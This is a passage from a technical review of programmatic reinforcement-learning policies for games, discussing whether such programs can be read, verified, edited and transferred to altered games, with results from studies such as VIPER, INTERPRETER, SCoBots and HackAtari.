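| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The decision lists did better than the networks in all three settings. With both learning and evolution, they survived 202 steps longer on average (95 per cent interval 180 to 223). The true gap may be larger, because 902 of their trials reached the 2,000-step limit, compared with 479 of the networks'.

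But the networks were a weak baseline. With evolution alone, they survived for less time than agents that moved at random, which averaged 864 steps. A single-layer network also gives each input the same weight in every situation, while a decision list can respond to a plant differently when a carnivore is near. A two-layer network could do this too, so comparing programs with one would be a fairer test of whether the program form itself helps.

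## Whether people can read, check and edit the programs

Most papers on programmatic policies call their programs interpretable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis point out that the usual evidence is an example program printed in the paper. "Interpretable" covers four different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

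| Claim | Example from the three-line Pong policy | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A person can follow a decision | The paddle went up because the ball was higher | People explain correctly why the program acted |
| A person can predict its actions | With the ball at 80 and the paddle at 100, it will go up | People name the right action in new situations |
| Someone can prove something about it | It never moves away from the ball | A mathematical proof or an exhaustive check |
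| A person can change it safely | Aiming at a predicted height makes the paddle arrive earlier | The edit works and breaks nothing else |

A program can pass one of these tests and fail another. A computer can check a tree of several hundred rules in seconds, but nobody can keep it all in mind. The Centipede player that stays in its corner is easy to predict even for someone who has never seen its program.

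Much of the evidence that people can read these programs comes from researchers tracing their own, as Wilson and colleagues did with some of their best Atari-playing programs. This shows that experts can follow selected programs, but not how readable a typical one is.

### What makes evolved programs hard to read

Evolution selects programs for their scores, and clear code earns no points. The small Pong genome decoded earlier already has three common problems:

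- Node 5 is dead code, since nothing uses its result.
- Node 4 depends on a meaningless constant, 0.36, in a test that simply means "the ball is not higher than the paddle".
- Node 2 has no name. A programmer might have called it `ball_is_higher`, but a reader of the genome has to work that out and remember it.

Software can easily delete inactive nodes. Active code that makes no difference is harder to remove, because a test that is true on every recorded frame may still matter in some rare situation.

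Bloat makes programs even harder to read, check and edit. Useless code can accumulate because it doesn't lower a program's score. It may even help a program's descendants, because mutations to useless code do no harm. But a large program isn't necessarily bloated. Kelly and Heywood's program graphs grew because larger graphs scored better.

Programs that copy another policy can also be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which turns a trained policy into nested if-then rules in Python. In one test, it copied a human rule for fertilising maize, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program chose the same doses as the human rule, and an agricultural expert agreed that the inputs it relies on make sense. But a reader would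 struggle to recognise a simple schedule in the program, because it first tests whether a nitrogen reading minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5.

### Keeping programs small

The simplest remedy is to limit program size, as with the 40-node limit for the CGP players. Hu and colleagues limited their scheduling programs to a depth of four, which allows at most 15 tests, because large programs are hard to understand. They also proved, under some smoothness assumptions, that the maximum reward lost by the best program shrinks by a constant factor with each extra level. But each level also roughly doubles the maximum number of tests, so improving performance this way can make programs much longer.

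A softer remedy is to subtract a penalty for size:

$$\text{fitness} = \text{score} - \alpha \times \text{size}$$

Suppose one Pong program scores 20 with 40 nodes and another scores 18 with 8. If α is 0.1, their fitness (score minus α times the number of nodes) is 16 and 17.2, so the smaller program ranks higher. If α is 0.05, their fitness is 18 and 17.6, so the larger one does. The designer has to choose α before knowing how many points a simpler program will give up. Treating score and simplicity as separate objectives avoids this choice. The algorithm keeps each program unless another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other, and a person picks from the remaining programs at the end.

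Rewarding small size during the search can favor constant policies, which are the smallest and which evolution already finds too easily. It can also remove redundant code, which can help the search, as Dang and colleagues proved for logic functions. Simplifying the finished program avoids both problems. INTERPRETER does this by merging redundant branches. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, also simplify finished policies, because the trees that other methods extract from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably.

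The clearest figures for the cost in score come from VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER trains a decision tree to copy a neural policy. Like the car-racing method NDPS, it also learns from situations that the copy gets into, with the network supplying the right action. It gives each situation *s* the weight

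$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the future reward the network's policy expects, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the reward expected if it takes action *a* first. When the ball is far away in Pong, a wrong move costs almost nothing and the weight is near 0. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, a wrong move costs a point. The tree therefore uses its limited number of tests on the moments that matter.

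Bastani and colleagues gave the trees a list of positions and speeds in Pong as input and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. They compared VIPER with DAgger, which is the same procedure without the weights.

| Pong score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Getting the last point took six times as many nodes. Even smaller trees may exist, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance. Some tasks need far more nodes than Pong. For the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, VIPER needed a tree of 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

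The choice of tests can matter more than VIPER's weights. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a constant, so it can only approximate `ball_y < paddle_y` with many tests at different heights. INTERPRETER also lets trees test the difference between any two inputs, so this comparison takes one test. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat the neural policies on six of eight Atari games, while trees without the differences did far worse. Kohler and colleagues also found that VIPER's weights gave no advantage at a given number of nodes, perhaps because their trees could test these differences.

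### Measuring readability

Testing programs on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use substitutes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured about 40,000 policies without asking anyone to read them. They trained linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks to copy larger networks. They then rewrote the copies as plain Python with every calculation spelled out, and measured two things:

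- The time the program takes to choose an action stands for the effort of working through one decision.
- The program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

Running time and size can rank policies differently. A tree of 769 nodes contains 384 tests, but each decision uses only about nine of them if the tree is balanced. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by running time, but a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

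Simpler policies didn't always score lower. In Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and the best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small network. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the most complex copies failed to reach the target score. In Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, none of the copies reached the target score.

These measures don't account for meaning, so renaming `ball_y` to `b` would make a program smaller and therefore more readable by the second measure. They also work poorly for programs with loops, because the number of steps to write out can change from one decision to the next.

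Bashir and colleagues tested whether a program's meaning survives being put into words:

1. GPT-4 receives the program and a description of its language, and explains the program without programming terms or a line-by-line account.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 checks the explanation for programming terms.
3. A third copy receives the explanation but not the program, and tries five times to write a program that fits it.
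4. The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the best of the five attempts.

The researchers took 20 computer-generated and 10 human-written programs for the strategy game MicroRTS and added useless code that did not affect their behaviour. They added 10 or 23 lines to the generated programs and 38 or 71 to the human-written ones. The table shows how often the rewritten program made the same choice as the original, and how often its matches had the same result.

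| Programs and measure | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Generated, same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written, same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Dead code made the rewritten programs match the original's behaviour much less closely. With 23 useless lines added, they chose the same action as the original no more often than a different program picked at random from the generated set, which did so 73.3 per cent of the time.

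GPT-4 could have relied on its general knowledge of strategy games instead of the explanation, so Bashir and colleagues also asked it to write good programs without an explanation. Those programs matched the originals' results only 42 per cent of the time. More seriously, GPT-4 may understand code that people don't, and the experiment did not compare its scores with those of human readers. The researchers also wrote the useless code themselves, and dead code produced by evolution may be more or less confusing.

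Studies with people are rarer. Krishnan and colleagues note that research on learned game strategies has focused much more on how to find them than on whether players can understand them. To evaluate INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. They rated whether they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings on all three. But these are specialists' opinions about one simple game, and people can feel sure they understand a program and still predict its behavior wrongly.

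Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, designed a more direct test. They gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in four situations, recording their answers and times. The tree reads 16 numbers produced by a neural network, which have no names. One decision goes like this:

```
F13 = 6.81    is it 0.81 or less?     no
F7  = 0.00    is it 1.97 or less?     yes
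F11 = 11.71   is it 20.08 or less?    yes  ->  action 7
```

Anyone who can compare numbers can answer this correctly without understanding why Ms. Pac-Man moved. A better test would have people study the program and then show them only the game screen.

A readable copy of a neural policy can also misrepresent the original. In Lunar Lander, one of the trees that Qian and colleagues extracted matched its network in 78 per cent of situations but earned only 46 per cent of the network's reward. This problem doesn't arise when the program people read is the one that plays the game.

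### Proving that a program works

A proof can cover every situation, including ones that never came up in testing. Decision trees are well suited to proofs because each path is a short list of inequalities.

People can check a program for *robustness*, meaning that small errors in the inputs don't change the action. Suppose the three-line Pong policy receives 80 as the ball's position and 100 as the paddle's. If each reading could be wrong by up to 9 pixels, the action stays the same, because the worst case puts the ball at 89 and the paddle at 91. With errors of 10, both could be at 90, and the paddle would stop.

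Bastani and colleagues calculated this limit for their 769-node Pong tree in five random situations. Each calculation took less than three seconds, and the limits ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For a neural policy with the same inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The two sets of calculations used different software, so the times don't precisely measure the advantage of trees.

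A robust policy can still be a bad one. For example, a policy that always moves up is perfectly robust. To prove that a policy never loses, a verifier also needs the exact rules of the game. Bastani and colleagues did not have these for Atari Pong, so they built a simpler version in which the paddle is at the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides.

The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so a trip down and back up takes at most 40 steps. It is therefore enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to every later trip. Bastani and colleagues wrote the rules of the game and the tree as inequalities, and used the solver Z3 to search for a starting position from which the ball would not return in time.

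The Z3 solver found a flaw in a 31-node decision tree that had averaged a perfect score of 250 over 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible and added a rule at the top that chooses a safer action in that situation. Z3 then confirmed that the repaired policy never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. Each check took about five seconds.

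This is the strongest evidence for safe editing, because the proof covers the whole game after the change. But the game is tiny, and proofs often require simplifications. For a cart-pole policy, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation of the physics and proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

Software can also verify small neural networks. Kohler and colleagues ran 500 random checks per task on their copies, such as whether a lander close to the ground could ever fire its engine towards the ground. Verification time rose steeply with network size, so keeping a policy small helps with verification whether it is a program or a network.

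### The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

Reading a policy can also reveal that it plays well for the wrong reason. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots, which list the objects on the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and then choose an action. PPO trains a small network to choose the action, and VIPER then turns the network into a decision tree.

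When the researchers traced a decision in Pong, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent made little use of the ball's position. This works because the console-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable input.

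One traced decision is only a clue, so Delfosse and colleagues tested that clue by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents trained on screen images fell to the level of random play. *Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect a network's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles for the neural agents. These maps show which objects matter but not how the network uses them, so they had looked reassuring.

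Hiding the opponent also shows the neural agents an unfamiliar image, which could explain some of the collapse in their performance. In a second test, the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after returning the ball, and Kohler and colleagues report that many policies fail there too.

To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents. The new SCoBots played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Someone could have found the shortcut without reading any program, by hiding objects one at a time, but nobody had thought to do so for this famous game. The readable tree suggested which object to hide.

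### Editing the programs

INTERPRETER's Pong program had learned the same shortcut, using the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test. The edited program needed no retraining, unlike the SCoBots. It did as well as before in the normal game and no longer failed when the opponent stopped moving.

They made two other edits:

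- In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that is supposed to rescue divers, but the policy had learned to shoot enemies for points and leave the divers underwater. They put one rule at the top of a 32-node program: `if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.
- In Tennis, no single program matched the neural policy. They extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and wrote a rule to switch between them. The combination outperformed single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

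These results show that people can make useful changes to small programs, but the editors were the researchers who built the system, and they already knew what was wrong. The Seaquest rule also overrides every rule below it whenever its condition is true, even if an enemy is directly above the submarine. Playing many rounds of Seaquest would show how often that matters, but it would not rule out a rare failure the way Z3 did for Pong, which is a simpler game.

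### Opaque detectors and very long programs

One objection is that a readable program may cover only the easy part of the task. If a neural network finds the objects, a person can see that the paddle went up because `ball_y` was small, but not why the network gave `ball_y` that value. The Ms. Pac-Man tree is the extreme case, because even the names of its inputs are missing.

One reply is that people can test a detector separately by comparing its output with the true positions, which they can't do with a network that never outputs the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with a deliberately poor detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and added random errors of about 3 pixels to positions. The agents scored about as well as before on every game but Kangaroo. However, these agents used a neural network to choose actions, so the result doesn't show that a decision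 tree would perform equally well with such a detector.

Any proof also depends on the detector. The 769-node Pong tree could tolerate errors of at most 2.8 in the five situations tested. If those units are pixels, a 3-pixel detector error could change the action in all five. People can therefore read and verify only part of the agent, namely how the policy responds to a list of objects, but that was enough to reveal the Pong shortcut.

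Coding agents raise a different problem, because they can write more code than anyone wants to read. Even if every line is clear, the program's behaviour may depend on how hundreds of lines interact. Weng's argument about coupling complexity therefore applies to human readers too.

Defenders of agent-written code can reply that, unlike evolved programs, it usually has meaningful names, comments and separate functions, so someone who wants to know how a Breakout player aims can go straight to the aiming function. Tests can show whether an edit has broken something. Some agent-written programs, such as the 2048 player, are also short.

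A language model could explain the longer programs, but Kohler and colleagues warn that its explanation may reflect prior knowledge of the game instead of what the code does. Names and comments in the code can also mislead readers. For example, the Pong program of Kuang and colleagues has the wrong label for "up".

None of the user studies or readability measures above covered programs written by coding agents. To test such programs, researchers could plant a fault, such as a rule that follows the wrong paddle, in a long agent-written player and record how many programmers find it and how long they take.

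## Whether programs keep working when the game changes

A policy can do well in its training game and fail when the track has sharper turns, gravity is stronger or the opponent behaves differently. Researchers call tests under such new conditions out-of-distribution tests. Papers on programmatic policies often report that programs pass these tests and neural policies fail them. The best-known evidence comes from car racing and the grid world Karel.

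### New tracks and larger grids

Verma and colleagues trained both programs and neural networks to drive on an easy track and a hard one in the racing simulator TORCS, then ran each driver on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The programs finished all four new tracks, while the neural networks crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

They also tested sensor failure by randomly blocking engine speed and track position, the two sensors that the acceleration program reads. With a 50 per cent chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easy track before crashing, and the neural driver drove 21 metres. On the hard track, they drove 1,477 and 71 metres. Blocking these two sensors should have hurt the program more, since the neural driver had 27 others to use.

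Trivedi and colleagues ran programs that LEAPS had found on small Karel grids on 100-by-100 grids. The programs kept their perfect scores in StairClimber, where the robot climbs a staircase to a marker, and in Maze. On the large grids, neural policies with the same tests for walls and markers scored 0.00 in StairClimber and 0.04 in Maze, and VIPER's decision trees scored 0.00 and 0.10.

Neural policies that received the whole grid also scored 0 on both tasks. Their input grows with the grid, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain them from scratch on the large one. Their scores therefore show that they couldn't learn either task on the large grid, and don't measure transfer.

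### Drivers with a cautious reward

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the racing programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly. The neural drivers had learned from a reward that encouraged speed. At each step it is

$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where *V* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the car's distance from the middle. The original experiment used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new drivers with β = 0.5.

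For a car moving forwards, the reward equals *V* times (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |*d*|), so driving faster raises the reward only while the part in brackets is positive. If the car points straight along the track, that holds until |*d*| reaches 1 under the original reward and 0.5 under the cautious one. If the car is in the middle of the track, the limits are angles of 45 and about 27 degrees. The cautious reward therefore penalises speed at much smaller deviations from the line.

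The table gives average lap times in seconds. The last column counts only drivers that had learned to finish their training track.

| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward | Cautious drivers that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 61 | 54 | 77 | 13 of 30 trained |
| G-Track-2 | 100 | crashed | 108 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 111 | crashed | 114 | 69% of the 13 |
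| Aalborg (training) | 158 | 109 | 144 | 4 of 15 trained |
| Alpine-2 | 196 | crashed | 193 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 199 | crashed | 166 | all 4 |

Neural drivers can therefore handle new tracks, and changing one number in the reward was enough to produce some that do. The programs still look more dependable. More than half of the cautious neural drivers never learned to finish their training track, so only about a third of the 30 runs on G-Track-1 produced a driver that could also finish G-Track-2. All three runs of the program search produced drivers that finished the new tracks, but three runs are too few to be sure, since a method that works 60 per cent of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in five tries.

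Slow driving also doesn't fully explain the programs' success. On G-Track-1 the program was faster than the cautious neural drivers, yet it finished both new tracks and some of those drivers did not. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would fail on new tracks too if the search could optimise them better for the training track, but did not test this. They also did not repeat the blocked-sensor experiment.

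### A small network with the program's view

Rajabpour and colleagues limited the neural policy in Karel to the same local tests that LEAPS programs use. With only these tests as input, a policy can learn to follow the right-hand wall in Maze, which works in a maze of any size. A policy that receives the whole grid can instead learn patterns that hold only on small grids.

Trivedi and colleagues had already tried the narrow view with an LSTM, a type of neural network with memory. Memory helps because a robot going up a staircase can have the same surroundings as one going down. But the LSTM was hard to train and scored only 0.13 in StairClimber even on the small grid. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced it with a small ordinary network and added the robot's last action to its input, which gives the network some information about what the robot was doing without a memory to train.

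| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100 by 100 | Small network, small grid | Small network, 100 by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The small network matched LEAPS on two tasks and clearly beat it on two others. But LEAPS is a fairly weak example of program search, because Carvalho and colleagues' hill climbing scored perfectly on the small versions of all five tasks.

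In Harvester, where every square has a marker to collect, both methods failed on the large grid. The network was given 10,000 steps to clear about 10,000 squares. Picking up a marker and moving to the next square takes two steps, so even a perfect policy could have collected only about half the markers. The network scored 0.04, still far below that limit.

### Tighter parking spaces

The third comparison uses the parking task of Inala and colleagues. The gap between the two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues ran the search for state machines 30 times and trained 15 neural policies with DQN, then tested each policy from 100 starting positions.

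| | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Training gaps, share of attempts that succeeded | 26% | 86% |
| Tighter gaps, share of attempts that succeeded | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 tighter starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Neither method is reliable. DQN succeeds slightly more often in tight spaces, but its success rate fell by 68 percentage points from training to test, while the state machines' fell by 10.

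A developer would normally keep only the policies that pass every training test. Here that leaves two state machines and six neural policies. Both state machines also solved every tight space, and none of the neural policies did. If policy type made no difference, there would be a 1 in 28 chance that the two successes among these eight policies were both state machines. This is the best evidence for programs in the reanalysis, though it depends on only two policies.

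The task was also new to reinforcement learning. The original version only rejected policies that crashed or left the permitted area, so Rajabpour and colleagues had to write a reward for DQN. Given the racing result, a different reward might produce neural policies that transfer better.

### Representation, observation and reward

In the early experiments, programs differed from neural policies in form, but often also in how much they could see and how hard training had pushed them towards a high score. In the racing and Karel tasks, changing the reward or the observation removed most of the neural policies' disadvantage. The original results therefore can't show that writing a policy as a program makes it transfer.

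The language still helped in those experiments. A network usually gives some weight to every input, so it can pick up coincidences that hold only in training. The racing program had access to all 29 sensors, and the search produced a program that used two of them for acceleration. In Karel, people made this selection for the neural policy by removing inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues also knew which tests the earlier neural policies had failed. A developer who doesn't know how a game will change has less information for choosing a reward or an observation, so a language that favours short programs may be a sensible default.

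The expectation that programs transfer better than networks is only a starting assumption, because some transfer worse. For example, the drone-flying program graph of Szolc and colleagues transferred worse than networks to a denser forest.

### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would require something programs express easily and networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. As an example, they designed a maze with few walls and corridors two squares wide. A robot in the middle of such a corridor may have no wall to follow, so it must keep track of where it has been.

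They used FunSearch with the language model Qwen 2.5-Coder. After 21 iterations on mazes of 20 by 20 squares, it produced *breadth-first search*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths:

1. Put the robot's square in a queue.
2. Take the first square out of the queue. If it is the goal, stop and return the path to it.
3. Otherwise, add its open neighbours to the end of the queue, except those already visited, and store the path to each.
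4. Repeat from step 2.

Nearer squares enter the queue first, so the first path that reaches the goal is a shortest one. The program then converts the path into turns and moves. It solved all ten test mazes at the original size and all ten at 100 by 100. PPO with a GRU, another network with memory, averaged 0.09 at the original size and 0.11 at 100 by 100.

The FunSearch result comes from a single run, and the comparison has a serious weakness. Breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between squares, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge. The next square in the queue may be on the other side of the maze from the last one. A program with a map can search this way without moving the agent, and the program they printed reads the positions of all the walls and the goal. The prompt included instructions for getting them. A robot that can sense only the squares around it would have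 to walk to each square in the queue to look at its neighbours.

Rajabpour and colleagues describe a task in which the agent can sense only nearby squares. If the neural policy had that view, the program had far more information, and the experiment repeats the problem they found in earlier work. PPO also failed on the small mazes, which shows that it didn't learn the task, so its result is weak evidence about transfer. A fairer test would give both methods the map or both the local view. A problem without a textbook solution would also help, because a language model trained on code has almost certainly seen breadth-first search many times.

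### Flappy Bird with different physics

Ahmed and colleagues tested Code to Control on altered versions of Flappy Bird. They took three controllers that the language model had written for the ordinary game and made eight changes to the game's gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap width. A controller passed if it survived all 20,000 steps.

All three controllers passed without modification under four of the changes: stronger gravity, drag that depends on speed, a rise in gravity partway through the game, and narrower gaps. The code of one controller suggests why. At each step, it compares the bird's current height with the gap and flaps if the bird is too low, without predicting a whole flight. If gravity gets stronger, the bird drops too low sooner, so the controller flaps more often.

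The controller also measures the gap between the pipes instead of assuming a fixed size. Near a pipe, it flaps if the bird comes within a safety margin of the gap's lower edge. The margin is a quarter of the gap's height or 20 pixels, whichever is larger, so if the gap narrows from 120 pixels to 100, the margin falls from 30 to 25 without any change to the code.

When a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues kept the program's structure and searched for new constants, using feedback from the altered game without calling the language model again. Refitting restored full survival in three of the five failures they tried it on and improved the other two.

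Refitting the constants could not restore good play under reversed gravity. The controller flaps when the bird is too low, but a bird that falls upwards presumably needs to flap when it is too high. New constants can change the height at which the controller flaps, but they can't change "below this height" to "above this height". That requires editing the program. A language model could probably make the edit easily, but the experiment did not allow it.

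These results show that the controllers tolerate a fair amount of change, but not that they tolerate it better than networks do, because the reported transfer test includes no neural policy. PPO also learned to play the ordinary game well, and its policy might have worked under stronger gravity too. Refitting is a form of retraining, so the natural comparison would be a network given the same amount of extra training.

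### Altered Atari games

Atari games are hard to change because their rules are fixed and their source code is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes them by overwriting bytes in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, ten bytes hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Sometimes the right byte is hard to find. Pong stores the opponent's height in two places, and overwriting one of them has no effect because the game immediately replaces it.

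In one altered version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which exposes agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. PPO's average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. A PPO agent trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the network could play it.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using agents trained for 200 million frames. They focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The table gives scores in the original and altered games. IMPALA is a neural method that trains a larger network on many copies of the game.

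| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
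| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score *R* of random play in each version from the agent's score *M*:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

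If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, PPO's margin over random play falls from 38 points to 5, a change of (5 − 38) / 38, or −87 per cent. A change of −100 per cent would mean that the agent plays no better than random.

Some scores dropped simply because the change removed a way the agents had learned to collect points, rather than because of poor transfer. The Kangaroo agents earned many of their points by punching enemies, and the altered game has no enemies to punch. In the earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO scored 0 on this version even after training on it, because it never found the reward for reaching the baby kangaroo.

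People coped much better. Blüml and colleagues had at least eight people play each of 15 games and then an altered version. Average performance improved in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The comparison favors the people, because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed.

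The SCoBots, with their decision trees, are the closest thing to a programmatic policy in the study. They lost 20 per cent of their human-normalised score overall, the smallest loss of any agent. Their scores fell by less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games used in the human study. They still did badly on most gameplay changes.

Changes of colour had little effect on the SCoBots or on neural policies that received objects instead of raw pixels. Much of this robustness therefore comes from the object-based input. A list of positions stays the same when the paddle turns red, whether the policy is a tree or a network. This fits the Karel result, where changing the input let a neural policy transfer.

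The two studies did not test evolved pixel programs, program graphs or players written by language models. Recolouring the screen would probably disrupt the evolved Kung-Fu Master player, which mostly chooses its punch by the average value of the pixels. The Centipede player that always fires from the corner ignores the screen, so recolouring could not affect it. This robustness has little value, so a test of evolved programs would need to change the gameplay as well as the colours.

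A person may be able to repair a program, as Kohler and colleagues did with their Pong program. These tests don't measure that advantage.

### Programs that learn the test by heart

A program can also fit its training conditions too closely. In the TopOff task, the robot walks along a row and puts a second marker on every square that already has one. The LEAPS program for this task finds a marker and adds another, and it does this exactly three times. That earns most of the available reward on a small grid, but a large grid has many more markers, and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.21. The program for Harvester is a fixed list of actions with no loop, so it cannot cover a bigger grid.

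Both programs are written in a language with loops, which made a general solution possible. On small grids, however, a shorter list of steps that happened to work earned the same reward as the general solution. Varying the grid size during the search would have exposed the difference.

Timing and luck cause similar problems. Codex's fixed route through Montezuma's Revenge works only if the game responds the same way every time. A search can also select a program because of a few lucky episodes, as happened with the evolved Atari players that Cofala and colleagues retested.

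Gumin and colleagues score each program by its worst result across levels whose walls and starting positions come from different random seeds, to guard against programs that succeed by luck. The search eliminated most programs on the first level, so it needed an average of only 1.07 episodes per program.

When a search tries many programs, testing them on only a few levels lets some poor ones pass by luck. If a poor program has a 20 per cent chance of getting through any one level, it gets through five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Among two million such programs, about the number that enumeration tested per game, 640 would pass. With 50 levels, practically none would. Gumin and colleagues used 50 seeds for games with one continuous episode and as few as five for games where each episode contains many short tasks. Having many tasks in an episode also makes a lucky pass less likely.

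The programs' reported scores come from the same levels the search used to choose them, while the PPO agents played on fresh seeds. Running the programs on new levels would take only a few minutes of computing and would show how much of each program's score carries over.
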